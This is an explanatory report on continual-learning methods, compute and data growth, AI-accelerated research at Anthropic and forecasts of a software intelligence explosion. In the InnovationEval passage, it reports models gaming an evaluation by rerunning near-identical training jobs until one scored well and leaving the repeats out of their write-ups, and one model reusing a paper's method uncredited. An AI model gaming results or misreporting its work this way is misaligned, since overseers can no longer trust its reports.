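On texts of 128,000 tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted slightly better than an ordinary transformer that could look back at the whole text, and it processed the text 2.7 times faster. But training it on short texts took 3.4 times as long.

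The method is very bad at remembering exact details. When the researchers hid a passkey in a text of 128,000 tokens, the ordinary transformer found it 99% of the time and the new model 6%. The 8,000 tokens still in view are about 6% of such a text, so the new model apparently found the passkey only when it was among them. At the law firm, a model like this might absorb the house style but forget a case number. The tests also started the model from the same parameters for each text, so they don't show that it can build up knowledge from one session to the next.

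### Layers that update at different speeds

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. In a transformer, the attention layers respond to every new token, while the layers that hold most long-term knowledge never change after training. The researchers add layers that update at rates between these extremes, some every few hundred tokens and others every few thousand. Layers that update often adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned, while slower layers keep it longer.

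In one test, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their input. An ordinary model could do this when given one language at a time, but after being given both in sequence, it translated little better than it could have from pretraining alone. A model with three extra levels of memory was also given both, and it came close to the results the ordinary model achieved when given each language separately.

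Extra levels need more memory, and frequent updates take more computation. Versions without full attention are still weak at exact recall. When models had to find a long identification code in 16,000 tokens, Behrouz and colleagues' main design succeeded 25% of the time and an ordinary transformer 41%. The researchers say they haven't solved catastrophic forgetting in general, because a network of limited size has to discard some information to make room for more.

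### What is in use and what is still research

| Method | Main limit | Typical failure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, then compaction | Length of the input | Summary leaves out details | In everyday use |
| Notes and retrieval | Choosing and finding the right note | Outdated or mistaken rules | In everyday use |
| LoRA | Small number of added parameters | Forgetting, and poor grasp of consequences | In use, with occasional updates |
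| Sparse memory layers | Number of slots the update may change | Learning less | Research |
| Training while reading | Size of the updated layers | Loss of exact details | Research |
| Layers at different speeds | Size and number of levels | Gradual overwriting | Research |

Updating parameters is easier when a model has one narrow job. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch data on 25 product configurations to train models that help decide when machines need maintenance. Methods designed to learn each new configuration without forgetting earlier ones cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. The owner of such a model can easily retest it on every old configuration, but nobody can retest a chatbot on everything people ask it.

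Robots may need to adapt even faster. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model, also still at the research stage, that adjusts while a robot is planning, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

### Giving one copy's lessons to all the others

When an experienced lawyer leaves, the firm keeps only what that person wrote down or taught to colleagues. But a company can copy a model's notes or parameters exactly. If a thousand copies each worked for one day and pooled everything they learned, each could start the next morning with a thousand working days of experience, or about four years' worth. Much of that experience would be repetitive, but no group of people could share what they learned so quickly.

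Developers already pass on what models learn by training a new model on material gathered from earlier ones and releasing it to everybody, but sharing notes is faster. Tablan and colleagues gave each of their two models the notes that the other had written. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points with Claude's notes, and Claude's rose by 7 points with Mistral's. The models were again working on the tasks the notes came from, so this shows that one model can use another's solutions, but not that pooled notes would make either model generally more capable. Another study they cite found that a model can do worse with borrowed notes than with none, because the notes include habits that suit only the model that wrote them.

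Pooling changes to parameters is harder. If two copies learn different things, adding both sets of changes to one model can cause the same interference as in the café example. Training one model on both copies' experiences together would avoid much of this interference, but the developer would have to collect the data, run the training and test the result, as with any new version.

Much of what a model learns at work also shouldn't be shared. A law firm's date format is useless to other firms, and its clients' affairs are confidential. A wrong rule in a shared store can also mislead every copy of the model that reads it. The system that Tablan and colleagues tested therefore screens new notes for malicious or low-quality content and ranks them partly by whether agents later found them useful.

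## What do trends in compute, data and algorithms imply for capability growth?

If training compute and software keep improving at their recent rates, effective compute will grow about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in roughly three years. This projection is very uncertain, mainly because estimates of software progress vary widely and because software may improve more slowly if compute stops growing. AI systems have also begun to speed up AI research, so growth could be faster than past rates suggest.

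### How fast are the inputs growing?

Stanford's 2025 AI Index implies that training compute for notable AI models grows about 5.3-fold a year (as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months*, 2026). Kim and colleagues cite fourfold annual growth for pretraining compute. Fourfold is a reasonable round figure, although Ho, in a review for Epoch AI, saw little growth in training compute over the previous year.

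A lack of money could slow this growth. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending continued to quadruple each year, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion a year by the third quarter of 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at only $105 billion a year in August 2026, so revenue or investment would also have to rise very quickly.

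The supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which Epoch AI announced in November 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the world's total capacity has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will fall towards the same rate. A laboratory whose compute grows fourfold a year would then multiply its share of the world's capacity by 1.6 each year, so if it started with a tenth, it would have all of it in about five years. Electricity is another limit, since the power needed for training doubles about every year.

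The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Reinforcement learning benefits from the added inference capacity because the model has to generate all its rollouts.

Human-written text is the input closest to running out. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that the public stock was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), after adjusting for poor quality and for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

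Llama 4 Scout used about 40 trillion tokens in 2025. The AI Index reports that language model datasets double every eight months, and at that rate a model would need 300 trillion tokens in early 2027. If data only doubled every year, in line with the Chinchilla split for compute that grows fourfold a year, models would reach that point about a year later. The stock of web text grows by only 3% a year, so its growth won't delay the date much. But developers can also buy examples, generate text and train on a model's own successful attempts, so reaching the limit needn't stop progress.

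Ho's best guess is still that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. One comparison in the review for Epoch AI suggests a lower figure of two to five times a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU. Software progress would slow if useful ideas became harder to find, or if many of them worked only with more compute.

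### Projecting effective compute

Annual growth in effective compute is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in software efficiency. When training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. The table shows the results for other rates.

| Compute growth per year | Software growth per year | Effective compute per year | After two years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
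|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 144 | 2.8 years |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 40,000 | 1.3 years |
| 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 56 | 3.4 years |
| 1 (no growth) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6.3 years |

If a laboratory's compute grew only as fast as chip sales, the thousandfold increase would take about eight months longer. The uncertainty about software matters much more, because after two years the high estimate gives over 600 times as much effective compute as the low one.

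The differences in loss are smaller than the differences in effective compute. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, 64 times the effective compute removes 52% of the loss above its minimum, 144 times removes 59% and 40,000 times removes 85%. These percentages come from extrapolating the formula well beyond the training runs used to fit it. We also can't infer from them which jobs a model will be able to do.

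### Would software keep improving without more compute?

The last row of the table assumes that software would still improve threefold a year if compute stopped growing. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that it would improve more slowly, because the transformer's advantage over older networks seems to increase with compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much difference this makes. With the actual growth in compute, software efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer limited to 10<sup>18</sup> operations over the same period, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. These figures are rough, because Gundlach's team has since halved its estimate of the total gain it can explain.

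If a freeze on compute slowed software in the same proportion, a threefold yearly improvement would become about 1.7-fold. Effective compute would then take more than twelve years to grow a thousandfold, about twice as long as in the table. Growth may be even slower, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and researchers may not find another improvement as large.

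The gains from some other techniques also seem to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that puts the gain at sevenfold with 10<sup>22</sup> operations and another that puts it at twentyfold with 10<sup>20</sup>. Reinforcement learning probably works better at larger scale, because weak models succeed too rarely to learn much from it. Data filtering may help small training runs but not very large ones.

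Forethought points out that scale-dependence could also make future progress faster than we would expect from past rates. Each increase in compute may make new algorithms worthwhile that nobody could have noticed in smaller experiments. If compute stopped growing after another large increase, researchers might still have many of these algorithms left to find, though it is hard to estimate how many from past rates of progress.

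### What follows if better data is the main driver?

A freeze on compute would matter less if most software progress came from better data. Ho suggests that developers might improve models a great deal just by building better RL environments. Progress would then depend on how quickly they could obtain good tasks, examples and ways of checking results.

Capability growth would also be uneven. A program can check code or a formal proof at almost no cost, so developers can give a model as much practice as they can afford. For common professional work, such as drafting legal answers, developers can pay experts for examples and rubrics. Progress would be slowest where a task is too rare to justify the expense, where results take years to appear or where people disagree about what counts as good work.

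Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a useful test of this prediction. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

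On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This is a problem for developers who want models to grade work that no program can check, because training would then reward the weaker answer.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, saw a similar pattern that month. In their update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly". But models did badly on two tasks requiring judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical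 arguments.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. These trials support the claim that there is a gap, but they can't show that it is growing, because that would require giving several generations of models the same open-ended tasks. Fable 5.2's 82% suggests that models are improving at hard-to-check work, even if more slowly. Some of the gap may also come from missing context, since an employee has had months to learn what colleagues find useful.

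### How much has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

If AI did the research and engineering itself, the rates in the projection would no longer be a good guide. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and studying internal data to find out how much of this work AI was doing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them.

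The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

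METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other things probably helped start it in late 2025. Improvements in reinforcement learning are one likely cause.

Outsiders can't check most of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The index also gets less reliable as models approach the highest possible scores on its tests.

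Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. When unreleased internal models are included, the faster pace seems to have continued after the jump.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which it sets at twice the earlier pace. It based this on its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. Cotra (2026) argues from METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

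If the doubled pace lasted two years, developers would make as much progress as in four years at the old rate. In the 12-fold projection, effective compute would grow about 20,000-fold instead of 144-fold.

### Can a model make a research discovery by itself?

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives a model a whole research project, in which it must invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. The first results show that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

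The human method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received a good existing method to improve on, 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it made training much slower, and Owen and Bye lower the figure to 15% after adjusting for that and leaving out gains from repeated runs. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

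Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A laboratory using these models would need people to check every result, which would use up much of the time saved.

Newer models were no better at completing the task, although the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, without crediting the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with the idea in the first place.

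One project is not enough to measure how close models are to automating research. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The results are compatible with METR's. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. A company can work much faster when AI writes its code, runs its experiments and prepares its data, even if people still choose the ideas and check the conclusions.

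The same is true of the work on training data. Models already do part of it, but payments to human experts have kept rising, at least at Mercor.

### How much faster must the researchers be working?

Cotra uses the growth rates from the projection to argue that doubling the overall pace requires far more than doubling the researchers' speed.

1. At the old pace, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Twice the pace means two years of growth in one, or 144-fold.
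2. Training compute still grows only fourfold, so software has to improve 36-fold instead of threefold. That is 3.3 years of software progress in one year. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 years, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
3. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour has increased, it has to increase by the square of the software speed-up. That means 4 to 9 times as much labour.
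4. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. To keep going at the new pace, researchers now need perhaps 10 times as much labour.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people often misjudge their own productivity and step 3 assumes that labour accounts for half of research progress. If labour accounted for a third, the range would be 8 to 27.

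Cotra says that a simple extrapolation of this acceleration leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. This extrapolation assumes that each improvement in the models speeds up the researchers enough to offset the growing difficulty of the research.

### When would the loop keep accelerating?

Suppose AI systems do all the research and computing power stays fixed. Better software makes them more productive, so they improve the software faster. But each further improvement takes more work to find.

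Researchers describe the balance with a number r, the returns to software research. Every time the total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2<sup>r</sup>. The next doubling needs twice as much effort, from AI researchers who are now 2<sup>r</sup> times as productive. It therefore takes

2 ÷ 2<sup>r</sup> = 2<sup>1−r</sup>

times as long as the one before.

At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.5, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. If r is 0.7, they take about 15 and 18 months, so the loop gradually slows. Writers call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

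Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and Ho discusses two reasons to correct them. Many assume that software improves threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold for the same research effort, r should be about twice as large, because ln 10 is about twice ln 3. But the estimates also attribute gains from training larger models to researchers. If larger models account for half the progress, as Forethought's 7 and 13 months suggest, r should be about half as large. The two corrections would roughly cancel, leaving r near 1, where a small error could change the predicted outcome.

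The main objection to an intelligence explosion is that computing power is limited. First, automated researchers that think ten times faster still have to wait for their experiments, and ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. Second, if the best algorithms show their advantage only at larger scales, researchers with a fixed amount of compute can't benefit from them.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest form of the first objection. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace through extra research labour, without faster growth in compute. But experiments could still limit progress later, and the findings provide little evidence about algorithms that depend on scale. METR reportedly saw no bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic removed that part of the analysis.

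Davidson now considers an explosion moderately more likely but far from inevitable. Even without one, he expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times faster. Ho, who wrote before METR's assessment, expects compute to be a strong limit and puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%.

### Does it matter that models need so much experience?

Patel's argument that developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions holds for common tasks, but not for rare, local or fast-changing ones. Automating a wide range of tasks would therefore require either more efficient learning or memory good enough to substitute for it.

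In two respects, AI research is one of the occupations where inefficient learning matters least. Automating this single occupation would be worth almost any amount of training, and many of its results are easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster or a small model reaches a lower loss.

There are few examples from which to learn which ideas deserve a large training run, because a laboratory can afford only a few such runs. If the best ideas work only at scale, millions of experiments on small models won't replace those examples. People with good judgement learn from a handful of large runs, and models may need to learn more efficiently to do the same. Models could do without that improvement if people kept making these decisions while AI did everything else.

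If models automated AI research, they could look for a more sample-efficient algorithm themselves. Human-level sample efficiency might then result from automated AI research rather than be a condition for it.

These arguments lead to very different expectations for the next two years. The table gives published forecasts where they exist, and otherwise what each view implies.

| View | Is human-level sample efficiency needed? | Expected in 2027 and 2028 |
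|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Mowshowitz | Not to automate AI research | Rapidly compounding progress, if current trends continue |
| Davidson | Not to automate AI research | Automation sooner than he had expected, with faster progress but not necessarily an explosion |
| Patel | Not for common, repeated work | More skills through more data, and higher demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026 |
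| Byrnes | Current methods lack something important | A new algorithm could arrive at any time, and trends in compute and data wouldn't predict it |
| Bouchard | Yes, for general AI | Models still fail at unfamiliar work, and general AI remains far off |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Not the main limit | Capabilities improve quickly, but organisations change more slowly and set the pace of AI's effects |

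The first three rows are partly compatible, since AI could speed up its own development while most employers still needed people. The clearest short-term forecast comes from Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year.
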